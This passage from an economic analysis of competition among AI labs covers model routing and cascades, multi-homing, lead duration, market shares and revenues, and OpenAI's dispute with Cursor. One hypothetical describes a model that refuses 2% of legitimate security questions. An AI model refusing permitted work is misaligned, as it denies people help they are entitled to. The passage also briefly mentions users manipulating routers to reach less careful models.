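The survey's figures for models in production, rather than in testing, are lower. OpenAI's models were in production at 78% of the companies and Anthropic's at 44%. These percentages add up to 122%, so between 22% and 44% of the companies had both in production. In a separate panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit, which Wang and colleagues also report, about 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% must have used both. However, this panel counts applications as well as API use.

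A company can use several models and still rely almost entirely on one. For example, a company that sends 92% of its requests to GPT, 5% to Claude and 3% to Gemini could still switch quickly, because it has already approved and connected the other two. The number of suppliers that customers use is therefore a better guide to how fast they could leave than to how many have left, which is better judged by how they divide their requests.

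### How a router chooses a model

A company with access to several models can use software to choose among them. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) describes two methods, which a company can combine. A router can predict which model a request needs before any model answers. A cascade tries a cheap model first and uses a stronger one only if the first answer fails a check.

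A system that does both works like this:

1. It estimates how difficult the request is from the type of task, the amount of material to read and the form of answer required. Length is a poor guide, since "Is this contract valid?" is only four words long.
2. If the request looks easy enough, it goes to a cheap model. Otherwise it goes straight to a strong one.
3. A program checks the cheap model's answer, for instance by running code against a set of tests or by measuring how confident the model was in each word.
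4. If the answer passes, the customer receives it. If it fails, the strong model starts again, and the customer pays for both attempts.

Suppose the cheap model costs $0.50 per task and the strong one $5, every task starts with the cheap model, and 70% of tasks stop there. The average cost is

$0.50 + 0.30 × $5 = $2.00

This saves 60% compared with sending everything to the strong model. If the check costs $0.25, the average rises to $2.25. The cheap model costs a tenth as much as the strong one, so trying it first saves money as long as more than 10% of tasks stop there, ignoring the cost of checking.

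A cascade may also make more mistakes. Suppose the strong model would get 95 of 100 tasks right on its own. In the cascade, the check lets through 4 wrong answers from the cheap model, and the strong model fails on 4 of the 30 tasks that reach it, for a total of 8 mistakes instead of 5. The cascade saves $300 and makes 3 more mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake costs less than $100. A mistake probably costs less than that in a product description but more in a bank transfer.

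A check can also test the wrong thing. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a model copies details from an invoice. A program can confirm that the account number is there and that the total is a number, but both could still be wrong.

### What routing saves in practice

In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several routers on the same 13 models. The best router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest single model, at up to 31.7% lower cost. When they ignored cost, the best gain in accuracy was about 4%. FrugalGPT, a pioneering cascade, struggled to save money without losing accuracy. It had earlier reported savings of up to 98%, according to *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026).

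Several routers did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. OpenRouter's commercial router had 24.7% lower accuracy than GPT-5, but it chose from a different and much larger set of models, so the comparison reflects the available models as well as the router's choices.

Cascades did better in Bouchard's *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), which tested eight mostly older or smaller models. For the same budget, a cascade of two models was 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and added at most 0.43 points in the rest. The third model often gets the same questions wrong as the second.

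*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect router would cut costs by 85% while matching the quality of the best single model, or make 54% fewer errors if cost didn't matter. No real router can match this, because it can't know which models will be right before they answer.

Real routers fall short largely because they learn which models are good on average rather than which one suits a particular question. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average, and the best was still 10 to 30 points below a perfect router. One of the strongest methods looked up similar questions and chose the model that had done well on them. Ten times as much training data and larger, better-trained software for reading the questions together added only 1.24 points on average.

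A router that relies only on each model's average accuracy saves little money. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a cheap model is right 90% of the time, a strong one is right 99% of the time, and the customer wants 98%. Because the router can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, it has to send 89% of all questions to the strong model. Even if the cheap model costs only a twenty-fifth as much, the bill is just 11% lower than it would be if the strong model answered everything.

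Routing can also save much less when the requests sent to the strong model are long. At the same prices, a router that sends only 2% of requests to the strong model would cut the bill by 94% if all requests were equally long. If that 2% needed 100 times as much text per request, it would cut the bill by only about 32%. The strong model's seller would then keep most of the revenue while handling only 2% of the requests.

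### Easier to win, easier to lose

Using several models and routing automatically between them make a lead easier to win but harder to keep, so they raise share sensitivity and lower lead persistence. Higher share sensitivity increases the temptation to release early, while lower lead persistence reduces it.

For the hypothetical lab from the start of the report, a lead was worth $4 billion if half of the ten points of market share it gained stayed for another year. Now suppose all the lab's customers have a second supplier ready. The lead brings in 20 points, but the lab keeps none of them after the lead ends. An early release is then worth $2 billion, so the lab has less to lose by finishing its tests. The lead would have to bring in 40 points to be worth $4 billion again.

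A lab that waits can also win its customers back when its model is ready. But each new release gives the same customers another reason to switch, so the pressure to hurry returns every few months. In the earlier contest between speed and safety, which left out persistence, labs put half their resources into speed instead of a third when share sensitivity rose from 1 to 2. Multi-homing, or using several models, therefore makes labs safer only if it reduces the lasting gains from speed by more than it increases the immediate ones.

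OpenRouter's figures suggest that shares can move quickly when switching is easy. Anthropic's share of use there peaked at about 50% in early 2025, Google's passed 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI then took a large share from both after releasing a fast, cheap coding model in August. Even when switching is easy, some customers don't move to the best model, and many apparently preferred Claude for reasons other than the trouble of leaving. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while Demirer and colleagues saw little effect on the leading models from OpenAI and Google.

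Routers could make market share more sensitive to small differences in quality that people would ignore. Suppose Model A answers 71% of questions correctly and Model B answers 70%, at the same price. Both are right on 60% of the questions, only A on 11% and only B on 10%. A router that uses only average scores would send every question to A. A perfect router would send B the 10% that only B gets right, and would get 81% right overall. It would still need B for those questions even if A improved on the others. Better routers could therefore protect specialised labs from losing all their business to a slightly better general model.

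Market share also depends on who controls the router. GPT-5's built-in router chooses among OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI can send an easy request to a cheaper model without losing the customer. An independent router could send that request to a rival's model. Companies that make AI applications can also route requests, and Wang and colleagues found that large companies increasingly buy such applications instead of building their own. One application maker could then switch labs for thousands of users who don't know which lab's model they are using.

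### Could routers choose safer models?

Some routers already account for risk. Elbakoury and colleagues describe fixed rules that send medical, legal, financial and security questions to a stronger model even when the questions look easy. Such rules matter because high average accuracy can hide serious failures. In one of the paper's examples, a cheap model is right on 99% of all requests but wrong on every question about a certain kind of drug interaction, yet a router with a target of 99% accuracy could send it every request.

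A router could also subtract a penalty from the score of any model that leaks private data or follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page. Customers would have good reason to want this, because they would bear much of the damage. Where small differences in score determine which model gets a lot of the business, a careless lab could lose many sales because of even a modest penalty.

A company that uses AI to summarise contracts gains almost nothing by avoiding a model that also helps criminals build weapons, because the harm falls on other people. Its router would take that danger into account only if the company cared about it for other reasons, or if a law or an insurer required the company to do so.

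Labs could lose business through routing because their models are cautious. Suppose a lab's model refuses 2% of legitimate questions about computer security because they resemble requests for help with an attack. A cascade that counts a refusal as a failed answer would pass those questions to another model. A router trained on the results might then stop sending the first lab any security work, including the questions its model would have answered.

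A router that rewarded safety would also need protection from its users. The 2026 survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* warns that people can manipulate routers to get better answers than the routing policy calls for, or to run up the operator's costs. Someone seeking a less careful model might use similar tricks. A large customer could avoid this problem by setting a safety standard for every model its router may use. A lab that failed the standard would then lose all of that customer's routed work, including the easy requests its model handled without harm.

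## Competition for the market and competition in the market

A router lets labs compete for every request. At the opposite extreme, companies compete once for the right to serve everybody, and the losers sell nothing until the next contest.

Harold Demsetz described competition for the market in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). Economists generally assumed that if one company could supply a whole town at the lowest cost, it would overcharge unless the government controlled its prices. Demsetz pointed out that many companies can bid to be that supplier. His example was a state that needs licence plates for cars. Suppose the best bidder can make a plate for $5.00 and the next best for $5.50. If the lowest price wins, the best bidder has to offer slightly less than $5.50. It then serves the whole market but earns a profit of less than 50 cents a plate.

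Oliver Williamson objected in 1976 that bidders compete on less equal terms when the contract comes up for renewal, because the current supplier already has the equipment and knows the job.

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter described competition for the market without an auction, and the market for AI models has no auction either. A company finds a better product or a cheaper method, dominates its market and earns high profits until another company displaces it in the same way. Schumpeter thought this mattered far more than price competition between similar sellers. He also thought that fear of the next invention restrains a dominant company even before a rival appears.

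Demsetz and Schumpeter both describe competition for the market, in which companies compete to dominate it for a time. Competition in the market is the more familiar kind, with several bakeries selling bread in the same town on the same day. The two should leave different traces in the data:

| Test | Competition for the market | Competition in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between first and second | The leader makes most of the sales | Several companies sell enough to survive |
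| How long leaders last | Long enough to earn back the cost of winning | Leaders may change often, but each change moves few customers |
| When profit comes | Losses at first, then high profits while leading | Modest profits for several companies at once |
| What entrants can do | They have to displace the leader | They can live on a small share |

If a company still earns high profits long after rivals have matched its product, its lead has become a lasting position that neither column describes well.

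### Who leads in AI, and for how long

The gap in capability between the top labs is now very small. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Epoch AI scores them at 155.55 and 155.85 on its capability index. The top score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about eight days of progress.

A small lead on Epoch AI's index can later reverse. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that it had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In another edition of the index, GPT-5.5 Pro leads by 161.29 to 161.00. Epoch AI explains that a model's score can shift as results for other models come in. A customer choosing between the two in June would have learned very little from knowing which ranked first.

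The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, notes that the top model's lead over its competitors seems to have shrunk from 26% to 6%, and concludes that this is no longer a winner-take-all market. The percentages mean little, because the index behind them has no natural zero. The conclusion also requires evidence about sales, since products of similar quality can have very unequal sales.

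Labs stay at the top of the index longer than single models, which typically last about seven weeks. OpenAI held the record from September 2024 to the end of March 2025, first with o1-mini and then with o1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 passed it. OpenAI also led from 11 December 2025 until at least 9 June 2026, with four successive models. The lead has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4, or roughly once every three to four months, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data.

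Some of these changes happen because a lab that loses the lead hurries to get it back. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival displaced it from the top of the leaderboard, for example after Google DeepMind did so in August 2024.

### Turnover in sales

Sales also shift quickly between developers on OpenRouter, where Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most used models in December had 20% of the market four months earlier, and that none existed ten months earlier.

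xAI's turn at the top was brief. According to the investor Tunguz, use of its models on OpenRouter fell from nearly 6 trillion tokens a week in late 2025 to 0.6 trillion by April 2026. If xAI had won the market in Demsetz's sense, it would have kept those customers at least until the next contract.

No lab ever held the whole market on OpenRouter. Different models led in different kinds of work, and most customers didn't buy the best model available. When tokens are ranked by the intelligence score of the model that produced them, even those at the 90th percentile came from models well below the top score. A lab could therefore have the most capable model and still have nothing to offer a customer who wanted cheap translation.

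OpenAI earned the most revenue in the industry from late 2022 until Anthropic passed it in 2026, while the lead in capability changed hands many times. OpenAI's lead in consumer users has lasted longer, at least over Anthropic.

A lab's capability score changes on the day it releases a model, but its revenue changes only as customers choose again. If 5% of customers reconsider their supplier each month and all of them pick the leading lab, a lab that starts with 30% of the market has about 37% after leading for two months. Two months after losing the lead, it still has about 33%. The same changes in capability could therefore be followed by large swings in revenue or hardly any, depending on how often customers reconsider.

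### Profits and entrants

The evidence on profit is harder to interpret. OpenAI lost money even while it led in both capability and revenue. Those losses could be a bid for future dominance, as in competition for the market, or a sign that rivals had kept prices too low to pay for research, as in competition in the market. The two explanations should become easier to tell apart when growth slows, because only the first predicts that the surviving firms will be able to raise their prices.

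Anthropic's revenue is more informative, because most of it comes from models less than six months old. That fits Schumpeter's account, in which profits last only as long as a firm's lead, although the same customers may be buying each new Claude model.

New companies can reach the top, but only with a lot of money. xAI reached the top of OpenRouter about two years after it was founded, yet the number of companies with closed models on the platform stopped growing in April 2025. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

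Developers that trail the leader can still limit what it charges. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. A customer who can wait that long can usually get today's best capability from any of several competing hosts.

### How a short lead could become a lasting one

A lab that has the best model for two months could use that lead to gain an advantage that outlasts the model. The clearest example is becoming a default, such as the assistant that opens when someone holds down a button on a phone. Most people never change their defaults, which is why Google has paid so much to be the default search engine.

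A phone maker that lets labs bid for a place on its phones is running something like Demsetz's auction. Suppose the place is worth $3 billion to Lab A and $2.8 billion to Lab B, whose model is slightly worse. Lab A wins by paying just over $2.8 billion and keeps less than $0.2 billion. It gains millions of users, but most of the profit goes to the phone maker. If Lab B could offer only $1 billion, Lab A would keep almost $2 billion.

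Phone and software companies can also add or replace AI suppliers. Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024, and in January 2026 announced that Google's Gemini models would help power a new version of Siri. Microsoft built the assistant in its office software on OpenAI's models and began adding Anthropic's in September 2025. In both cases, the company that owns the phone or software holds the lasting position, and the lab is a supplier it can replace. Google is in a stronger position because it owns both Gemini and Android.

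Exclusive deals with cloud companies work similarly. If a hospital has approved only Microsoft's cloud, and only OpenAI's models are available there, the hospital will use OpenAI even when Claude is better. During most of the period that Demirer and colleagues studied, Amazon's and Google's clouds offered Claude while Microsoft's offered OpenAI's models. Microsoft has since added Claude, so OpenAI now has to compete for that hospital. An exclusive deal also cuts a lab off from the customers of every other cloud, so a lab has to be paid well to accept one.

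Owning chips and data centres gives a company capacity that its rivals may not be able to buy. Tunguz argues that success in AI coding requires computing power, models and a product that reaches programmers, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have all three. xAI had one of the largest computing clusters in the world, but its popularity still collapsed. Anthropic pays xAI's parent company, SpaceX, $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, which relays a TechCrunch report. At that price, SpaceX earns $15 billion a year from a rival and has less to gain by displacing it.

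### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

A lab can also refuse to supply its rivals. Programmers who use the code editor Cursor can choose among models from several labs, including OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion in June 2026 to compete with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The deal made OpenAI a supplier to a direct competitor, which was also training its own model with Cursor.

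On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and provide no new ones in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives trust as the reason. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel only for a limited time after a change of owner.

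Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said in a statement quoted by tbreak that the company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that OpenAI had turned access to its models into a competitive weapon and that this would strengthen Codex.

Cutting off Cursor would have been much more effective if OpenAI had had no close rivals. Suppose OpenAI makes $10 a month from each programmer who uses its models in Cursor and $20 from each one who uses Codex. Cutting off Cursor pays only if more than half of these programmers move to Codex. The others can stay in Cursor and choose Claude, Gemini or Grok. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic was planning to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Programmers could also have kept using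 OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new date. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, including the most advanced, Astra. The agreement also adds protections around how SpaceX may use the models and their output, but the companies have not published the details or the price.

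OpenAI may have got the safeguards it wanted, or may have decided it couldn't afford to lose the sales. TechCrunch suggested the second, since OpenAI was trying to raise revenue before going public, but Clubic stressed that this is conjecture. Both explanations fit a market where a customer refused by one supplier has other good ones.

The threat still had an effect. OpenAI's policy of withholding new models lasted 96 days, about twice the median time a model stays at the top of Epoch's index. A refusal can therefore deprive a rival of one or two generations of models, even if it ends in an agreement. A lab could also preserve its lead by protecting its models' output, if that stops a competitor from training on it.

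### What an extra month in the lead is worth

Suppose customers spend $5 billion a month on AI models, and leading wins a lab an extra tenth of the customers who choose a supplier that month. If every customer chooses again each month, an extra month in the lead brings in $500 million. If only 5% choose each month, it brings in $25 million that month, but these customers stay for 20 months on average, so the total is again $500 million.

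Slow turnover in revenue therefore doesn't by itself make an early release more valuable, because it lowers share sensitivity and raises lead persistence by amounts that cancel out, apart from interest. It does make an early release more valuable when spending is growing. If each customer's spending rises by 3% a month, the extra month is worth about $1.2 billion with the slow customers and still $0.5 billion with the fast ones. AI spending has been growing quickly, so labs have a reason to hurry to win customers who rarely switch.

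Companies that host open-weight models compete in the market, and a month's advantage brings them little more than a month's extra sales. Competition among closed models sold to developers is closer to Schumpeter's succession of leaders, but each leader takes only part of the market. The $0.5 billion estimate fits this segment best, because many developers can switch quickly. Consumer chatbots look more like the slow case.

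Competition for defaults and exclusive contracts is competition for the market, so the value of releasing a month earlier depends on when the customer chooses a supplier. Releasing in March instead of April may be worth nothing if the phone maker decides in June, but could determine who wins a contract lasting years if it decides on 31 March. Even then, a lab that misses the contract by waiting loses only the profit it would have made after paying for it, which was less than $0.2 billion in the example with a close rival and almost $2 billion in the one without.

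## Consumer chatbots and business customers

The slow customers in that example are roughly the people who chat with an AI assistant, and the fast ones are companies that pay by the token. OpenAI has most of the chat users, while Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI from the companies. The size of each lead depends heavily on the measure used.

### How large is ChatGPT's lead?

The analytics company Sensor Tower (2026) estimates how many unique users each AI assistant has across its app and website. At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of these users, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3% (The Indian Express, 2026). Every other assistant had less than 5%. ChatGPT had about 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million.

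Graphite, a search-marketing agency, counts sessions, which are visits to a chatbot's website plus uses of its app. It estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026 and that every rival had less than 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

Both figures could be right. Suppose ten people use chatbots, and some use more than one. Each user of A opens it 40 times a month, each user of B 8 times and each user of C 9 times.

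| Chatbot | Users | Share of all users counted | Sessions | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 47% | 360 | 81% |
| B | 6 | 32% | 48 | 11% |
| C | 4 | 21% | 36 | 8% |

Nine of the ten people use A, but its share is only 47% because each person is counted once for every assistant they use, which makes 19 users in total. Sensor Tower seems to calculate its shares the same way. All three of its shares imply a total of about 2.4 billion, which looks like the sum of every assistant's users rather than a number of people.

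ChatGPT's users also spend more time with it. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) cites Sensor Tower's estimates that each person spends about 215 minutes a month on ChatGPT, compared with 120 on Claude and 100 on Gemini. Among these three assistants, ChatGPT has 55% of the users but, at those rates, 71% of the time. That share is still lower than Graphite's figure, which is based on sessions rather than minutes and uses Similarweb data for a later month.

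ChatGPT's share looks smaller when only website visits are counted. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October 2026, compared with 24.7% for Gemini and 11.7% for Claude. These figures also come from Similarweb. But Seorce's *Is AI Killing Google Search?* cites an estimate by Graphite that only 17% of AI use happens on the web. If that is still true, ChatGPT would need about 86% of app sessions to reach 81% overall.

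The estimates for Grok are harder to reconcile. Apptopia, another data company, put its share of the chatbot app market at 15.2% in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), while Sensor Tower put it below 5% of users in May. Small differences between these estimates therefore mean little.

The sources agree that ChatGPT's share fell over the year to May 2026. Sensor Tower measured it at 65.3% in December 2024, 52.8% in December 2025 and 46.4% in May 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026). ChatGPT kept gaining users, so its share fell because rivals grew faster. Its sessions have been rising again since July.

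### Who gets companies' money?

The best-known surveys of business spending come from investors in the labs. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that OpenAI received about 56% of large companies' spending on AI models in a survey by a16z, an OpenAI investor. The companies expected OpenAI to get 53% in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each.

Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 American decision-makers in November 2025, two months before a16z published its results. Menlo put Anthropic first with 40% of companies' spending on models, followed by OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. Each survey favours the lab that the investor behind it partly owns, though that doesn't show that either firm distorted its results. Very large companies may have bought more from OpenAI because many of them could get its models through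 Microsoft, and investors may find it easier to reach customers of the labs they know.

Ramp, a corporate card provider, can see what businesses pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the American businesses Ramp tracks paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. A year earlier, OpenAI's share was the same and Anthropic's was 16.6%, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

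Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 businesses, and Ramp counts any payment during the month as adoption (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). A company with one $20 subscription therefore counts as much as one that spends $10 million. A company that buys Claude through Amazon pays Amazon, so Ramp may not count it as an Anthropic customer. Ramp also shares many investors with Anthropic, including Coatue and GIC (Freedom Bunker, *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending*, 2026).

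Spending is far more unequal than adoption. The median business on Ramp spends about $16 per employee per month on AI. Among the top 1% of spenders, the median is about $10,200, and this group accounts for 80% of what Ramp's businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Most are venture-backed companies in technology, finance or technical services. Kharazian notes that their spending tends to rise and fall together, so both labs could lose revenue at once if investors gave these companies less money.

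### Seats, tokens and coding tools

Companies buy AI in different forms, which surveys don't always separate. A seat licence gives one employee access for a fixed monthly price, while API customers pay by the token. Vendors can sell a coding tool either way, and may buy the models behind it from another company.

Microsoft is well ahead in user licences. More than 90% of the companies in the a16z survey paid for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, and about 70% used GitHub Copilot, its coding tool. But employees may not use the products their companies license. Salience reports that the number of Americans using the Microsoft 365 Copilot app each month fell by 31% in the year to May 2026, although people can also use the assistant inside Word or Excel without opening the app.

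One purchase can add to two companies' market shares. When a business pays for GitHub Copilot and its programmers choose Claude, Microsoft sells a seat and Anthropic sells tokens to Microsoft. Microsoft could therefore lead in coding seats while Anthropic led in the models that write the code. In 2025, GitHub Copilot and Cursor together brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue, according to a VentureBeat report that Freedom Bunker cites.

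Coding is much of the reason that having many users doesn't guarantee a large income. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the business AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Claude Enterprise users who don't write code bring in an average of less than $75 a month each, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

### One number for concentration

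Economists often summarise a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

A monopoly has an index of 1, and four equal firms have an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would be just as concentrated. In Sensor Tower's consumer figures, the three largest assistants contribute 0.464² + 0.277² + 0.103² = 0.303. The others together add less than 0.01, since each has under 5%.

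| Measure | Leader | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer users (Sensor Tower, May 2026) | OpenAI | 0.31 | 3.3 |
| Consumer sessions (Graphite, September 2026) | OpenAI | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| Business spending (a16z, expected for 2026) | OpenAI | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Business spending (Menlo, 2025) | Anthropic | 0.28 | 3.5 |

The market is concentrated by any of these measures, since the 2023 US merger guidelines treat an index above 0.18 as high. But the consumer market looks either slightly less concentrated than the business market in the a16z survey or about twice as concentrated, depending on whether one counts users or sessions.

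The index doesn't depend on which company leads, so the a16z and Menlo results look fairly similar even though they put different companies first. It also doesn't measure how often customers switch. Two labs that split the market equally have an index of 0.5 whether their customers never leave or choose again every day, but the incentive to release a model early is very different in those two markets. Ramp's adoption shares don't fit the formula because many businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic.

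### Few users, more revenue

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic's was $16.8 billion. Yet Claude had less than a quarter as many monthly users as ChatGPT in May.

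| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion | 45% |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion | 63% |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $16.8 billion | 63% |

These quarterly figures are unaudited. OpenAI's first two are estimates, calculated backward from its reported growth of 18% in the second quarter and nearly 50% in the third. The second-quarter growth rate comes from *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar.

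Companies often quote a run rate instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, OpenAI told investors that its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, although another report had put it at $70 billion. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $40 billion for OpenAI and $67 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's own figure is higher because its sales grew during the quarter.

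Gulf News also warns that the two labs have calculated revenue differently. For sales on a cloud company's marketplace, for example, a lab may record either the customer's full payment or only what is left after the cloud company's cut. These marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express. If the share was the same in the third quarter and Anthropic excluded half of that money, its revenue for the quarter would still be about $12.8 billion, so this kind of difference is unlikely to account for its whole lead.

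Anthropic's revenue comes mainly from a small number of large accounts. According to Sacra, the 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months provided 74% of its revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. That averages about $2.2 million a year for each large customer and about $230 for each smaller one.

OpenAI earns about half of its revenue from consumers. Half of a $50 billion run rate, divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, is about $21 a year per user. At that rate, a typical company in Ramp's top 1% spends as much on AI per employee as OpenAI earns from almost 6,000 ChatGPT users.

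### Why consumers and businesses choose differently

Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can't easily tell whether another one would have given a slightly better answer, so habit and a familiar name matter a lot. The same seems to be true in offices. Techzine (2026) reports that ChatGPT was still far ahead in 2026 among 50,000 users of the time-tracking program DeskTime, while Gemini had 14.4% of chatbot use and Claude had 8.6%.

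Free access also protects the leader, because a rival can't undercut a price of zero. Most users never compare subscriptions, since only about 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users have one. Advertising helps OpenAI keep serving the rest for free. By May, about 17% of daily users had seen ads in ChatGPT. A lab without advertising has to pay for its free users with money from subscriptions, business sales or investors.

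Gemini's growth shows how a rival can get around both habit and price. Huang attributes it partly to Gemini's place in Android and Google's other services, where people come across the assistant without looking for it. This advantage doesn't depend on Gemini having the best model at the time.

So share sensitivity is probably low among consumers, at least for small differences in quality, and lead persistence is high. ChatGPT's lead has still shrunk considerably, though its share of users took 17 months to fall 19 points on Sensor Tower's measure. Part of that fall may be unrelated to quality, since many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made an agreement with the Department of War.

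The market share of office software seats probably responds even less to model quality. In the a16z survey, 65% of companies preferred established suppliers, partly because their products fit existing systems and are easier to buy. A company that renews its office software once a year won't reopen the decision because a new model scores two points higher on a benchmark. But this mostly benefits the software company rather than the lab that supplies its model.

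Performance is much easier to measure in coding. A company can give two agents the same broken program, see which one fixes it and compare the bills. Kharazian wrote in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (May 2026) that OpenAI's Codex did the same tasks as Claude Code more cheaply and that switching between them cost very little.

Contracts do little to keep business customers from switching labs. Kharazian writes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that large buyers have the stronger bargaining position, and that the contracts he has heard about rarely commit them to more than their normal spending. When a contract does, the lab gives a discount in return. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

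This suggests high share sensitivity and low persistence for APIs and coding tools. The quarterly revenues support the claim about sensitivity, since Anthropic's share of the two labs' combined revenue rose by 18 points in one quarter. OpenAI's revenue also grew that quarter, so Anthropic was mostly winning new spending rather than taking OpenAI's existing customers.

The third quarter fits less well with low persistence. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth partly to a period of weaker practical quality in its models, when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI was also cutting prices aggressively. If customers simply followed the best offer, Anthropic's share should have fallen a good deal, but it stayed at 63%. Some customers may not have finished testing Astra, which only appeared in September. Others may have built agents around Claude that would take months to move. One quarter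 of data isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Specialisation also keeps businesses from all choosing the same lab. In the a16z survey, OpenAI led in chatbots, company knowledge search and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. Gemini did well in many areas but was far behind in coding. A lab that improves its model's coding may therefore attract many programmers without gaining many call centres as customers.

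Between June and October, customer support rose from 0.8% to 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could classify. Kharazian expects businesses to prefer fast, cheap models to the most capable ones for this work. If so, a 20% lower price could help a lab a great deal in that part of the market, where being first with a better frontier model would matter less.

Business market share can also change by large amounts at once. Anthropic's five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion each on average. OpenAI would have to lose about 100 million average users to lose $1.7 billion in consumer revenue over nine months.

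## Search engines, cloud computing and operating systems as comparisons

ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so nobody yet knows how long a lead in AI can last. Search engines, cloud computing and operating systems have longer histories, and each market became concentrated for a different reason. Few people tried a second search engine, businesses found it expensive to leave a cloud provider, and programmers wrote software for the operating system most people already had.

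### Search: why people stay with Google

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches, although trying another search engine is free and takes seconds. In August 2024, a federal court in Washington ruled in United States v. Google that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. For more than a decade, Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine, with payments that reached about $26 billion a year.

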